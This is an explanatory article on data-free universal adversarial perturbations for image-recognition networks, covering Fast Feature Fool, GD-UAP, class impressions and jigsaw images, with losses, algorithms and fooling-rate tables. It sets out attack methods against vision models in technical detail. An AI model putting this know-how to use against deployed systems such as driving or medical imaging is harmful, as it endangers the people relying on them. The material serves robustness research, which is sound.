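# R. Venkatesh Babu's work on data-free universal adversarial perturbations

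## Universal perturbations and the reasons for building them without data

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern of noise that, when added to almost any photograph, changes the label an image-recognition network gives it. Researchers in Lausanne and Lyon described the first such patterns in 2016 and computed them from photographs like those the network had been trained on. Between 2017 and 2019, a group at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore published ways to compute them without any training images. The group took the success of these methods as a sign that the features such networks learn are fragile.

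R. Venkatesh Babu, who heads the group, is a professor at the institute and chairs its Department of Computational and Data Sciences. His laboratory, now the Vision and AI Lab, was called the Video Analytics Lab when the papers came out. Konda Reddy Mopuri, first author on all of them, was his doctoral student and is now an assistant professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Hyderabad.

*Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) is the first paper in the series and, to its authors' knowledge, the first to compute any adversarial perturbation without the target's training data. Later that year, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, trained a second network, a generator, to produce many different perturbations for the same target. NAG is not data-free, since the generator learns from 10,000 real training photographs, but later work reuses its design. In January 2018, Mopuri,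 Ganeshan and Babu (2018) extended the first method into GD-UAP and applied it to visual tasks besides naming objects, in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (journal version 2019). Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, then trained a NAG-style generator on synthetic images obtained from the target network.

### Networks, features and adversarial noise

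A photograph enters a network as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. A common input size is 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. A convolutional network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. In a convolution layer, small filters slide over the grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and most designs then replace a negative sum with zero. The result, called an activation, is high where the patch resembles the pattern the filter responds to. The next layer applies its own filters to these activations instead of the pixels, so early layers respond to edges and colours, and later ones to textures and parts of objects. These learned patterns are the network's features. Mopuri and Garg adopt the usual view that the convolution layers extract the features and a few fully connected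 layers at the end, where every unit receives every activation from the layer below, act as the classifier. The network outputs a probability for each possible label.

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs match the labels of a large image collection. Here that is mostly ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes and a separate set of 50,000 validation images for testing. Computing a perturbation changes only the noise, not the weights of the trained network, which is called the target network.

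In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that noise too faint for people to notice could change the label a network gives a photograph. Such noise is called an adversarial perturbation. Random noise of the same strength seldom changes the label, so the perturbation has to be optimised, usually using the network's weights. The early methods did this for one image at a time, and a perturbation that worked on one photograph mostly failed on others. But it often worked on other networks, even ones with a different architecture, so an attacker could compute it on an available network and use it against one whose weights were secret.

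Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that would serve for nearly all images. Write *k*(*x*) for the label that the network gives to image *x*. The pattern *v* has to meet two conditions:

- its size, ‖*v*‖, is at most a chosen limit ξ;
- *k*(*x* + *v*) ≠ *k*(*x*) for at least a share 1 − δ of natural images.

The fooling rate is the percentage of test images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. An image that the network originally misclassified still counts if its label changes, even to the correct one.

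### How the 2016 algorithm works

The algorithm is data-driven because it needs a set of real images as well as the network's weights. In the main experiments, the set held 10,000 ImageNet training photographs, ten per class on average. The pattern *v* starts at zero everywhere.

1. Take an image *x* from the set and add the current *v*. If the label already differs from that of the clean image, go on to the next one.
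2. If it does not, find the smallest extra push that carries *x* + *v* across the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible images that separates one label from another.
3. Add this push to *v*.
4. If *v* has outgrown the size limit, project it back, that is, replace it with the nearest pattern inside the limit.
5. After the last image, measure the fooling rate on the whole set, and go through the set again if the rate is below the target.

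Nobody can solve step 2 exactly for a deep network, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool, an approximate method that three of them had developed earlier. Each push is computed for a single image, and a later push or the projection can undo its effect, so the procedure passes over the images repeatedly. It does not look for the smallest possible pattern, and its result depends on the order of the images. Five different orderings gave five patterns for the same network that looked similar in style but pointed in nearly perpendicular directions.

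In most tests the limit was 10 on the scale from 0 to 255, so no colour value in any pixel could rise or fall by more than about 4% of the scale. The projection in step 4 then amounts to clipping every entry of *v* to the range from −10 to 10. For comparison, the largest value in an average validation image is around 250. The papers call noise at this strength quasi-imperceptible, meaning that people see the same picture, perhaps with a slight texture. The IISc papers keep the same limit, so their fooling rates can be compared with the ones below.

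The table gives the fooling rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured for six networks on the 50,000 validation images. They computed each network's perturbation without using the other five. The white-box rate is a perturbation's fooling rate on the network it was computed for, and the transfer rate is its fooling rate on a different network.

| Perturbation computed for | White-box rate | Transfer rates to the other five networks |
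|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

Random noise within the same limit changed only 8 to 13% of labels on these networks when Mopuri and colleagues tried it for the GD-UAP paper. (That paper's comparison column for the 2016 method differs a little from the table, with 80.8% for VGG-19, for instance. Some of its figures seem to come from the images used in the computation and to sit beside the wrong networks.)

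### Why one pattern can fool a network on most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked to the shape of the decision boundary to explain why one perturbation works on thousands of unrelated photographs. The smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it crosses. They computed this perturbation for many validation images on CaffeNet, scaled each to length one and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values, which measure how much of the whole lies along each independent direction, fell off quickly. They would have fallen off slowly if the boundary ran in unrelated directions near different images. Most of the perpendiculars therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images.

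In a further experiment, the team drew a random vector from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to images that had not been used to find the subspace. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them. A random vector of equal length from the unrestricted space fooled it on 10%, and the algorithm's perturbation on 85%. So the shared subspace accounts for a good part of the effect, and the choice of a direction within it for much of the rest. The team says only that universal perturbations exist "partly" because of the subspace. The measurements come from a single network and use a different size limit, a Euclidean length of 2,000 (an average image has a length of about 50,000), so the 38% is not comparable with the rates in the table.

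Finding this subspace required real images, because each column of the matrix is computed from one. But the network's weights determine the boundary, and a data-free method tests whether the weights alone are enough to find a direction that fools the network on most photographs.

### The case for dropping the data

In the abstract of his talk *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Babu (2023) described deep networks as "easily fooled by carefully crafted, imperceptible noise". Babu and Arun (2024), in a proposal for a doctoral project titled *Neuroscience-Inspired Methods for Improving the Robustness of Deep Networks*, name autonomous driving, medical diagnosis and fraud detection as uses where the consequences could be severe. The specific arguments for working without data come from the joint papers and belong to all their authors.

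One reason is that an attacker may not have the images on which a target network was trained. Mopuri and Garg call it unreasonable to assume access to them, and conclude that the 2016 method does not suit practical attacks. The GD-UAP paper applies the same objection to the transfer rates. All six networks in the table were trained on ImageNet, and the perturbations were learned from it too, so Mopuri and colleagues consider the transfer tests only "semi white-box", meaning that the attacker lacks the second network's weights but knows its training data.

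An attacker could use other photographs, or fewer. With 500 images, one for every two classes, the 2016 algorithm still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set, which the 2016 paper presented as a strength. But Mopuri and Garg ran the released code on three networks with sets of 500 to 10,000 images, found that the fooling rate rose with every increase, and concluded that the method depends on its data. In a more telling test, they computed perturbations for ImageNet networks from images in Places-205, a collection of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, and perturbations for Places-205 networks from ImageNet images.

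| Target network | Images used by the 2016 algorithm | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 93.3% |
| CaffeNet, trained on ImageNet | Places-205 | 73.09% |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 78.9% |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | Places-205 | 28.17% |
| CaffeNet, trained on Places-205 | ImageNet | 77.21% |
| GoogLeNet, trained on Places-205 | ImageNet | 52.53% |

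The loss is severe for GoogLeNet but moderate for CaffeNet, where an attacker with the wrong photographs would still do well. Without any photographs, the method fails. When Mopuri and colleagues gave it random noise with the mean and pixel range of real images, the resulting pattern fooled GoogLeNet on 10.56% of images, hardly better than the 10.29% for plain random noise. With no input images at all, the algorithm did not converge.

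The 2016 objective is also specific to classification. Steps 1 and 2 check whether a label has changed, which has no direct counterpart for a network that estimates the distance to every point in a scene, because its output is a number for each pixel. Other researchers had built universal perturbations for segmentation (labelling each pixel separately), but they used training images and their own objective. GD-UAP is instead designed to raise the activations inside the network, whatever the output means. Speed was a lesser consideration. On the same graphics card, the 2016 algorithm took almost four hours for GoogLeNet, and Fast Feature Fool took about two minutes.

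The remaining argument, which concerns measurement, is the least secure. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri and colleagues describe the aim of data-free methods as understanding the "true stability" of a model, and treat the rates of data-driven methods as "a sort of upper bounds". That may be fair for attackers, since one with the training images can do more than one without. For the network, however, a data-driven rate is a lower bound, because a pattern that changes 93% of labels proves that the network can fail that often, however the pattern was found, and the worst case may be higher. A low data-free rate may mean only that the search was poor. A high rate gives information about where the weakness lies, because the search used little besides the weights.

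### What "data-free" still requires

All the data-free methods still require the target network's architecture and every learned parameter, because the attacker computes gradients through the network. If the target's weights are secret, the attacker needs those of a similar network and has to rely on the perturbation transferring to the target. The threat is therefore most realistic for networks whose owners publish the weights but keep the training images private. The experiments only simulate this situation, since their networks are trained on ImageNet, which is available to researchers.

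The methods still use some photographs. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020), a survey by a group unconnected with Babu's, defines a data-independent technique as one that uses no image from the distribution on which the target network was trained. This definition permits other images, and GD-UAP uses some. During the optimisation, Mopuri and colleagues repeatedly tested the current pattern on 1,000 photographs from an unrelated collection, such as Pascal VOC for ImageNet networks, and kept the version that fooled the network most often. They also used these tests to decide when to stop, but the photographs did not contribute to the gradients that shaped the noise.

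## Experiments with no images: raising the activations of every layer

The 2016 algorithm perturbs an image until its label changes, so it needs images. Fast Feature Fool needs only the network. Mopuri and Garg feed the network the noise pattern alone and adjust it to make the activations in every convolution layer as high as possible. They expected the pattern to cause similar spurious activations when added to a photograph, and the disturbance to build up from layer to layer until the last layers could no longer identify what the photograph shows.

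### The Fast Feature Fool objective

Write δ for the pattern, *K* for the number of convolution layers, and *m*ᵢ(δ) for the mean activation in layer *i* when δ is the only input. No mean is negative, because the network has already replaced negative values with zero. The optimisation minimises

Loss = −log( *m*₁(δ) × *m*₂(δ) × … × *m*ₖ(δ) )

while every entry of δ stays between −10 and 10. Because of the minus sign, a lower loss means higher activations. The logarithm avoids computing with products very close to zero, and it does not affect which pattern is best.

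A product works better here than a sum because it does not let one layer make up for another. Suppose that a network has two layers, and that one pattern gives mean activations of 10 and 0.1 while another gives 4 and 4. The sums are 10.1 and 8, which favours the first pattern even though the second layer barely responds to it. The products are 1 and 16, which favours the second pattern. The gradient, which determines how each pixel of the pattern changes, shows the same preference:

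∇Loss = −( ∇*m*₁/*m*₁ + ∇*m*₂/*m*₂ + … + ∇*m*ₖ/*m*ₖ )

The division gives each layer a weight equal to the inverse of its current activation. If two layers have mean activations of 10 and 0.1, a small increase in the weaker layer lowers the loss a hundred times as much as an equal increase in the stronger one. The division also cancels differences of scale between layers, so doubling a layer's mean activation lowers the loss by log 2 whether its typical values are in the thousands or the hundredths. Mopuri and Garg found that the product gave stronger patterns than the sum, but they give no figures.

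They left out the fully connected layers because they found the convolution layers sufficient. Each block in GoogLeNet runs several convolutions side by side and joins their outputs. For this network, they used the joined outputs and the convolution layers outside the blocks.

Later work casts doubt on including every convolution layer in the objective. In *TRM-UAP*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) used a related objective that raises the positive values in each layer and shrinks the negative ones, and they tried dropping the deeper layers from it. The fooling rate was highest when they kept only some of the layers, especially in the deeper networks. For ResNet-152, they left out the last 70% of the layers when raising positive values. These tests used synthetic images along with the pattern, so they are not a direct check on Fast Feature Fool, but they suggest that much of the fooling comes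 from disturbing the early layers.

### Clipping, rescaling and stopping

The pattern starts as random values between −10 and 10. Adam, a standard gradient method, then updates it, and after each step the program clips any entry beyond ±10 back to the limit.

Once an entry reaches +10, clipping cancels every further upward step. The loss has no minimum, so the gradient keeps pushing and the pattern quickly fills its permitted range. Mopuri and Garg therefore shrink the whole pattern to the range from −5 to 5 after every 300 steps, which keeps its shape and gives the entries room to move again.

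Mopuri and Garg stop optimizing the pattern when the loss levels off or when the fooling rate on 1,000 held-out images peaks. As in GD-UAP, they also use these images to choose which version of the pattern to keep, but they do not say which dataset the images came from. This selection probably adds little to the fooling rate, though neither paper reports a run without it.

### Fooling rates, transfer and run times

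The table compares white-box rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The random noise is uniform between −10 and 10. The GD-UAP column is for the version that, like Fast Feature Fool, feeds the network only the pattern.

| Target network | Random noise | Fast Feature Fool | GD-UAP, pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 12.62% | 81.59% | 85.96% |
| CaffeNet | 12.9% | 80.92% | 84.88% |
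| GoogLeNet | 10.29% | 56.44% | 58.62% |
| VGG-16 | 8.62% | 47.10% | 45.47% |
| VGG-19 | 8.40% | 43.62% | 40.68% |
| ResNet-152 | 8.99% | not tested | 29.78% |

Fast Feature Fool changes five to six times as many labels as random noise of the same strength, so the weights alone are enough to find a direction to which the network is unusually sensitive. But the method is much weaker on the larger networks. Depth can't fully explain this. VGG-F and CaffeNet have five convolution layers each and VGG-19 has sixteen, but GoogLeNet is deeper than VGG-19 and easier to fool.

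The 2016 algorithm fooled VGG-19 on 77.8% of the same images, so a much more damaging pattern exists that the data-free search missed. The lower rates for the larger networks are therefore not evidence that those networks are robust. When Mopuri and Garg started the search from the finished VGG-F pattern instead of random noise, the rates for GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19 rose by 2.3 to 2.5 percentage points. The search from random noise had evidently not found the best pattern it could reach.

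They then tried each of the five patterns on the other four networks. The patterns fool these networks on 30.71% to 56.18% of images, with a mean of 41.31%. The data-driven patterns transfer better overall, with the rates published by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaging 53.6% for the same 20 pairs of networks. GoogLeNet is an exception, as its data-free pattern fools the other four networks on about 44% of images and its data-driven one on about 42%. The GoogLeNet pattern also fools VGG-19 on 40.17% of images, nearly as many as the pattern computed for VGG-19 itself, so an attacker using this method on VGG-19 would gain little from knowing its exact weights.

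Fast Feature Fool is about a hundred times faster than the 2016 algorithm on GoogLeNet. It is also much faster on the smaller networks, taking 69 seconds instead of 3,507 for VGG-F and 54 instead of 3,947 for CaffeNet. The 2016 algorithm is slow mainly because it solves a separate problem for each photograph, not because it uses photographs. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that also uses photographs but takes about a minute, because it updates the pattern from whole batches of them.

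### What GD-UAP changed

GD-UAP keeps the product but replaces each layer's mean activation with its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared activations:

Loss = −log( ‖*l*₁(δ)‖₂ × ‖*l*₂(δ)‖₂ × … × ‖*l*ₖ(δ)‖₂ )

Here *l*ᵢ(δ) is the full set of activations in layer *i*. In a layer with two units, activations of (4, 0) and (2, 2) have the same mean, but their norms are 4 and about 2.8. The new loss therefore favours a pattern that strongly activates a few units over one that raises all of them a little.

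The other change is to when the pattern is rescaled. Late in a run, 300 steps may not be enough for the pattern to fill its range again, and halving it then weakens it without any benefit. Mopuri and colleagues therefore track the share of entries that have reached ±10, and halve the pattern only when that share has almost stopped growing.

They compared the two losses directly using real training images, with the new rescaling in both cases. The norm gave 91.54% against 88.35% on CaffeNet, 77.77% against 72.68% on VGG-16, and 66.68% against 65.43% on ResNet-152, an average gain of 3.2 points. The gain is smaller without images. GD-UAP averages 63.1% on the five networks where Fast Feature Fool averages 61.9%, and it does worse on both VGG-16 and VGG-19. Even this gain includes the effect of the new rescaling, so the new objective alone gained little. GD-UAP's larger improvements came from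 the range prior, which adds noise resembling the pixel values of real images.

Transfer did not improve either, at least from VGG-16. According to Zhang and colleagues, the GD-UAP pattern computed for VGG-16 with no prior fools VGG-19 on 38.20% of images and GoogLeNet on 34.13%. The corresponding rates for Fast Feature Fool are 41.98% and 34.33%.

The weakest result is the 29.78% for ResNet-152, a network whose blocks add their input back to their output. These added connections may explain the low figure. In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran the GD-UAP loss on real photographs and reached 95.81% on VGG-16 but only 78.48% on ResNet-50, a gap they attribute to the same kind of connection.

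However, the loss can give much better results on such networks. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, still maximise the logarithms of the layers' norms, but they feed the network enlarged crops of the unfinished pattern mixed with noise and give more weight to the crops that are hardest to disturb. They reach 85.65% on ResNet-152 and an average of 89.95% over five networks without using photographs in the optimisation, so the 29.78% was mostly due to a poor search for the pattern.

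Fooling rates depend heavily on the implementation, so a gap of a few percentage points between two papers is weak evidence that one method is better. When Liu and colleagues reran GD-UAP in different software, with the setup matched to their own method, it fooled VGG-16 on 90.01% of images and GoogLeNet on 45.87%. In the original data-free experiments, the rate was at most 63.08% for VGG-16 and at least 58.62% for GoogLeNet.

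### Networks trained on other images

Mopuri and Garg argue that a pattern computed without data is not tied to any dataset, so it should keep its effect on a network trained on different images. To test this, they applied patterns computed for ImageNet networks to networks of the same design trained on Places-205, the collection of scenes. They measured the fooling rates on its 20,500 validation images but published only the absolute change from the ImageNet rate. The table adds Places-205 rates calculated by assuming that every change was a decrease.

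| Network | 2016 pattern: change | 2016 pattern: rate on Places-205 | Fast Feature Fool: change | Fast Feature Fool: rate on Places-205 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 30.05 points | 63.25% | 18.59 points | 62.33% |
| VGG-16 | 18.89 points | 59.41% | 3.96 points | 43.14% |
| GoogLeNet | 24.50 points | 54.40% | 6.10 points | 50.34% |

(The Places-205 version of CaffeNet was really AlexNet, a close relative, which Mopuri and Garg think explains the larger drop there.)

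The data-free patterns lose less of their fooling rate. On VGG-16, Fast Feature Fool keeps 92% of its original rate and the 2016 pattern keeps 76%. But the 2016 patterns start so much higher that they still fool more images on all three networks, unless the change for GoogLeNet was a rise, which would put Fast Feature Fool ahead there, at 62.54%. Mopuri and Garg conclude that data-free perturbations can pose a more serious threat than data-driven ones, but this experiment supports only the claim that data-free perturbations depend less on the dataset.

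Their better evidence comes from a test in which the 2016 algorithm had to use photographs from a dataset the network wasn't trained on. Fast Feature Fool, with no photographs, beat it on all four networks. Its fooling rate was 56.44% against 28.17% on the ImageNet version of GoogLeNet and 78.08% against 52.53% on the Places-205 version. On the ImageNet and Places-205 versions of CaffeNet, it led by about 8 and 10 points.

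Oddly, the 52.53% is slightly below the 54.40% in the table, even though the algorithm had the weights of the network under attack and the pattern in the table came from a different GoogLeNet. The 2016 algorithm seems to make poor use of a network's weights when the images do not suit that network.

Other data-driven methods lose much less effectiveness when the photographs come from a different dataset than the network's training images. Weng and colleagues computed patterns for ImageNet networks from 20,000 ImageNet images, and then from 20,000 images in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. With the GD-UAP loss, the white-box rates were almost identical: 95.81% and 95.74% on VGG-16, and 78.48% and 78.69% on ResNet-50. When they optimised the pattern directly, most of the other losses they tried also showed only small differences. The clearest exception was a loss based on the margin between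 the right label and the highest-scoring wrong one, for which the average rate over three networks fell from 88.25% with ImageNet images to 77.50% with COCO images.

So the 28.17% result reflects the 2016 algorithm, and perhaps how little Places-205 resembles ImageNet, and can't be generalized to all unrelated photographs. An attacker who lacks the training set can usually download other images, which weakens the practical case for using no images at all. What can be learned from the weights alone is still scientifically interesting.

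### Segmentation and depth estimation

Mopuri and colleagues applied GD-UAP unchanged to segmentation and depth estimation, but they first needed a way to measure success there. They defined a generalized fooling rate for any performance measure *M* whose values run from 0 to *R*:

GFR(*M*) = ( *R* − *M*(perturbed output, clean output) ) / *R*

The clean output is the network's output for the same image without the pattern. The formula uses it in place of the correct answer, so the rate measures how far the output moves, whether or not the clean output was correct. If *M* is ordinary classification accuracy, the formula gives the usual fooling rate.

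For segmentation, *M* is the mean intersection over union. The intersection over union for a category is the area that both maps assign to it divided by the area that at least one of them assigns to it, and *M* is the average over all categories. A generalized fooling rate of 80% means that *M* between the clean and perturbed maps is 0.2. Mopuri and colleagues attacked four networks trained on Pascal VOC, which has 20 kinds of object plus background, and tested them on 736 images.

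| Segmentation network | Built on | Random noise | GD-UAP, pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-Alex | AlexNet | 14.29% | 80.15% |
| DL-VGG | 16-layer VGG | 10.66% | 55.90% |
| FCN-8s-VGG | 16-layer VGG | 9.24% | 49.42% |
| DL-RN101 | ResNet-101 | 8.8% | 37.06% |

The networks rank in the same order as they did for object recognition, with the small AlexNet design the easiest to disturb and the residual network the hardest. One would expect this if the attack acts on the convolution layers rather than on anything specific to naming objects.

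The depth experiments used two versions of Monodepth, a network that estimates the distance to every point in a single photograph. Mopuri and colleagues believed theirs was the first universal attack on networks that output continuous quantities. They tested it on 697 images from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. Here *M* is the share of pixels where two depth values agree to within a factor of 1.25. Perturbations made without data had a generalized fooling rate of 15.3% on the VGG version and 21.3% on the ResNet-50 version, compared with 0.4% and 2% for random noise.

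The damage was moderate when measured against the true distances. The share of pixels within the factor of 1.25 fell from 80.3% to 70.4% for the VGG version, and from 82.9% to 68.8% for the ResNet-50 version. Assigning every pixel the average depth of the training set scores 63.8%, so both networks remained more accurate than this crude baseline. Only patterns computed with the range prior or with real KITTI images made either network less accurate than the baseline, and even then not on every measure of error.

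## Experiments with synthetic images in place of training data

### The range prior

Feeding the network only the pattern creates a mismatch of scale. During optimisation, every input value lies between −10 and 10, but an attacker adds the finished pattern to photographs whose values run up to 255. If the pattern alone contributes 3 to a unit's weighted sum, the activation is 3. If a photograph contributes −50 to the same sum, the total is −47, so the activation is zero and the pattern has no effect on that unit. A pattern optimised alone may therefore score well by activating units that stay at zero for most photographs.

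In GD-UAP's second version, Mopuri and colleagues add the pattern to random noise on the scale of a photograph, which they call the range prior. The noise is Gaussian, with the mean of the training data and a spread that puts 99.9% of the values between 0 and 255. They generate a noise image at twice the normal size, take random crops from it, and vary these by blurring and rotation. The crops serve as stand-in images, that is, synthetic inputs in place of real photographs. With *d* for a stand-in image, the loss becomes

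Loss = −Σ log( ‖*l*₁(*d* + δ)‖₂ × … × ‖*l*ₖ(*d* + δ)‖₂ ), summed over the stand-in images.

The optimisation now uses the mean and range of the training images. The table compares the white-box rates with those for the pattern alone and for real training images, all with the same loss.

| Target network | Pattern only | Range prior | Real training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 84.88% | 87.02% | 91.54% |
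| VGG-F | 85.96% | 91.81% | 92.64% |
| GoogLeNet | 58.62% | 71.44% | 83.54% |
| VGG-16 | 45.47% | 63.08% | 77.77% |
| VGG-19 | 40.68% | 64.67% | 75.51% |
| ResNet-152 | 29.78% | 37.3% | 66.68% |
| Mean | 57.6% | 69.2% | 81.3% |

On average, noise at the right scale brings about half of the improvement that real images bring. On ResNet-152 it brings only a fifth. Transfer improves too. With the range prior, the VGG-16 pattern fools VGG-19 on 56.04% of images and GoogLeNet on 46.59%, up from 38.20% and 34.13%. (Zhang and colleagues list lower rates for the range prior, 44.07% and 36.79%, but these are still increases.)

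The benefit is smaller for segmentation, with rises of 3 to 6 points on three networks and a slight fall on DL-RN101. On DL-VGG, the noise worked better than the real training images, with a generalized fooling rate of 58.96% against 44.82%. Mopuri and colleagues attribute this to the background, which fills 65.4% of the pixels in those images. When they kept only the 2,833 images that were less than half background, the rate rose to 66.68%.

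### Class impressions

The target network does not confidently assign random noise to any class. When noise replaces training data, an attack that works by lowering the network's confidence in its initial prediction therefore has little confidence to reduce. To address this, Mopuri and colleagues used images that the target network classifies confidently in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*. They generated these images themselves and called them class impressions.

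Write *s*_c(*x*) for the score that the network computes for class *c* in its last layer. A step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*_c = exp(*s*_c) / ( exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*₁₀₀₀) )

A class impression is an image that maximises *s*_c, the network's pre-softmax score for a chosen class *c*. The softmax probability *p*_c is a less suitable target because it can also rise when the other classes' scores fall, and the resulting image then shows little of the chosen class.

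1. Start from random pixel values between 0 and 255.
2. Adjust the pixels by gradient steps that raise *s*_c. Along the way, rotate the image by up to 5 degrees, rescale it by a few per cent, shift its colours, crop it and add random noise between −10 and 10. This makes the label robust to small changes, as it usually is for a photograph.
3. Stop when *p*_c reaches a value drawn at random between 0.55 and 0.99, so that the set contains both easy and hard examples.

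Mopuri and colleagues made ten impressions for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, starting from different noise each time. The total of 10,000 matches the number of photographs in the 2016 experiments. The images look unnatural, with recognisable fragments of the class scattered in several orientations. Mopuri and colleagues call the weights the model's "memory" and the images impressions of its training data. But the procedure only guarantees that the network classifies each image as intended, and does not recover any particular training photograph.

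### Training the generator

The second stage trains a generator on the class impressions. This network turns ten random numbers between −1 and 1 into a pattern *v* the size of an image. Its final layer maps every value to between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by 10, which keeps the values within the limit of ±10. Training changes only the generator's weights.

The fooling loss is

*L*_f = −log( 1 − *p*_c(*x* + *v*) )

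where *c* is the label that the network gives the clean impression *x*. If the network still assigns that label a probability of 0.99 after the pattern is in place, the loss is about 4.6. At a probability of 0.1, it is about 0.1. The probabilities add up to one, so pushing *p*_c down pushes others up until one of them overtakes it and the label changes.

With this loss alone, the generator could produce the same strong pattern from any ten numbers. The diversity loss discourages that:

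*L*_d = −Σ *d*( *f*(*x* + *v*ᵢ), *f*(*x* + *v*ⱼ) ), summed over pairs of different patterns in a training batch.

Here *f* is the output of a chosen layer of the target network and *d* is a distance. Mopuri and colleagues used the final probabilities for *f* and the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors, for *d*. Both terms contain the same impression, so only a difference between the patterns can increase the distance. The generator minimises *L*_f + λ*L*_d, with λ set to 1.

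Making a generator's perturbations more varied lowers its fooling rate. Mopuri and colleagues measured this trade-off on a 50-layer residual network for NAG, the earlier generator with nearly the same design and losses. Raising λ from 0.1 to 10 increased the number of labels that made up 95% of the network's predictions from 253 to 348, but cut the fooling rate from 89.04% to 76.26%. The rates for these generators therefore probably understate what a single pattern could achieve with the same images.

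### Fooling rates with class impressions

The mean white-box rate over six networks is 76.41%, compared with 56.58% for Fast Feature Fool. Mopuri and colleagues present this as a gain of 20 points over the best data-free method, but they left GD-UAP with the range prior out of the comparison. Its mean is about 69%, which reduces the gain to about 7 points. Half of that gain comes from ResNet-152, where the rate rises from 37.3% to 60.72%. The rate improves by about 8 points on VGG-16 and VGG-19, and by less than 1 point on VGG-F.

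| Target network | Class impressions | NAG, real photographs | 2016 algorithm, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 92.37% | 94.10% | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 89.04% | 96.44% | 93.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 75.28% | 90.37% | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 77.57% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 72.84% | 83.78% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.72% | 87.24% | 84.0% |

The last column repeats the validation rates that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published. The summary table in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* has the same misplaced figures for the 2016 algorithm as the GD-UAP paper. It lists 78.5% for GoogLeNet, 77.8% for VGG-16 and 80.8% for VGG-19, but these appear to be the rates for VGG-16, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, respectively, on the images used to compute the patterns.

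*Ask, Acquire, and Attack* has a second error in the same table, which lists the class-impression rate for VGG-19 as 69.45%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 69.45% as the rate at which VGG-19's patterns fool VGG-16, and 72.84% as the white-box rate for VGG-19. Correcting this error raises the mean from 76.41% to 76.97%. Together, the two errors make class impressions look 11 points worse than the 2016 algorithm on VGG-19, when the difference is 5 points.

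Class impressions also help with transfer. Over the 30 pairs of different networks, the patterns fool 56.1% of images on average, compared with 45.1% for GD-UAP with the range prior and 52.3% for the 2016 algorithm, which used real photographs. Training against several networks can improve transfer further. Mopuri and colleagues trained one generator against CaffeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 together, using impressions that raised the average class score of all three. Its patterns fooled the other three networks on 68.52% of images, compared with 52% to 61% for generators trained against only one of the three.

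These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the images, because the move from GD-UAP to class impressions also changed the loss and added the generator. NAG is a better comparison.

### What a class impression is worth

NAG's mean white-box rate over the six networks is 88.3%. Replacing its 10,000 photographs with the same number of class impressions therefore lowers the mean by about 11 points. The drop ranges from under 2 points on VGG-F to more than 26 on ResNet-152.

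For ResNet-152, Mopuri and colleagues also trained NAG on different numbers of photographs:

| Training images for the generator | White-box rate on ResNet-152 |
|---|---|
| 10,000 class impressions | 60.72% |
| 1,000 photographs | 61.54% |
| 2,000 photographs | 73.19% |
| 4,000 photographs | 78.18% |
| 10,000 photographs | 87.24% |
| 50,000 photographs | 91.16% |

By this measure, ten impressions of a class are about as useful as one photograph of it. They compare better with photographs when the aim is to fool other networks. The ResNet-152 patterns made from impressions fool GoogLeNet and VGG-19 on 52.6% of images on average, 5 points below those made from 10,000 photographs. With 1,000 photographs, the average over these two networks and ResNet-50 is 39.46%.

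Mopuri and colleagues ended the paper by suggesting that information about the training data could be extracted from a network's weights for other tasks. The group later applied the idea to knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. This normally requires the large network's training images, but optimised images can replace them because the large network provides the outputs to be copied.

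### Jigsaw images

Class impressions are laborious to make because each new target network requires thousands of separate optimisations. Zhang and colleagues instead drew their stand-in images directly. They wanted images that were smooth within small areas, as photographs are, but had a mix of coarse and fine patterns, so they used random "jigsaw" images, some divided into many small pieces and others into a few large ones.

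They also chose a loss that does not need a confident label. It is the cosine similarity between the network's scores for *x* and *x* + *v*, which the optimisation minimises. This let them compare different inputs with the loss held fixed. The table gives their white-box rates, with results for ImageNet training photographs in the last column.

| Target network | Gaussian noise | Flat images | Jigsaw, one piece size | Jigsaw, varied sizes | Photographs |
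|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.5% | 80.0% | 89.1% | 91.1% | 96.5% |
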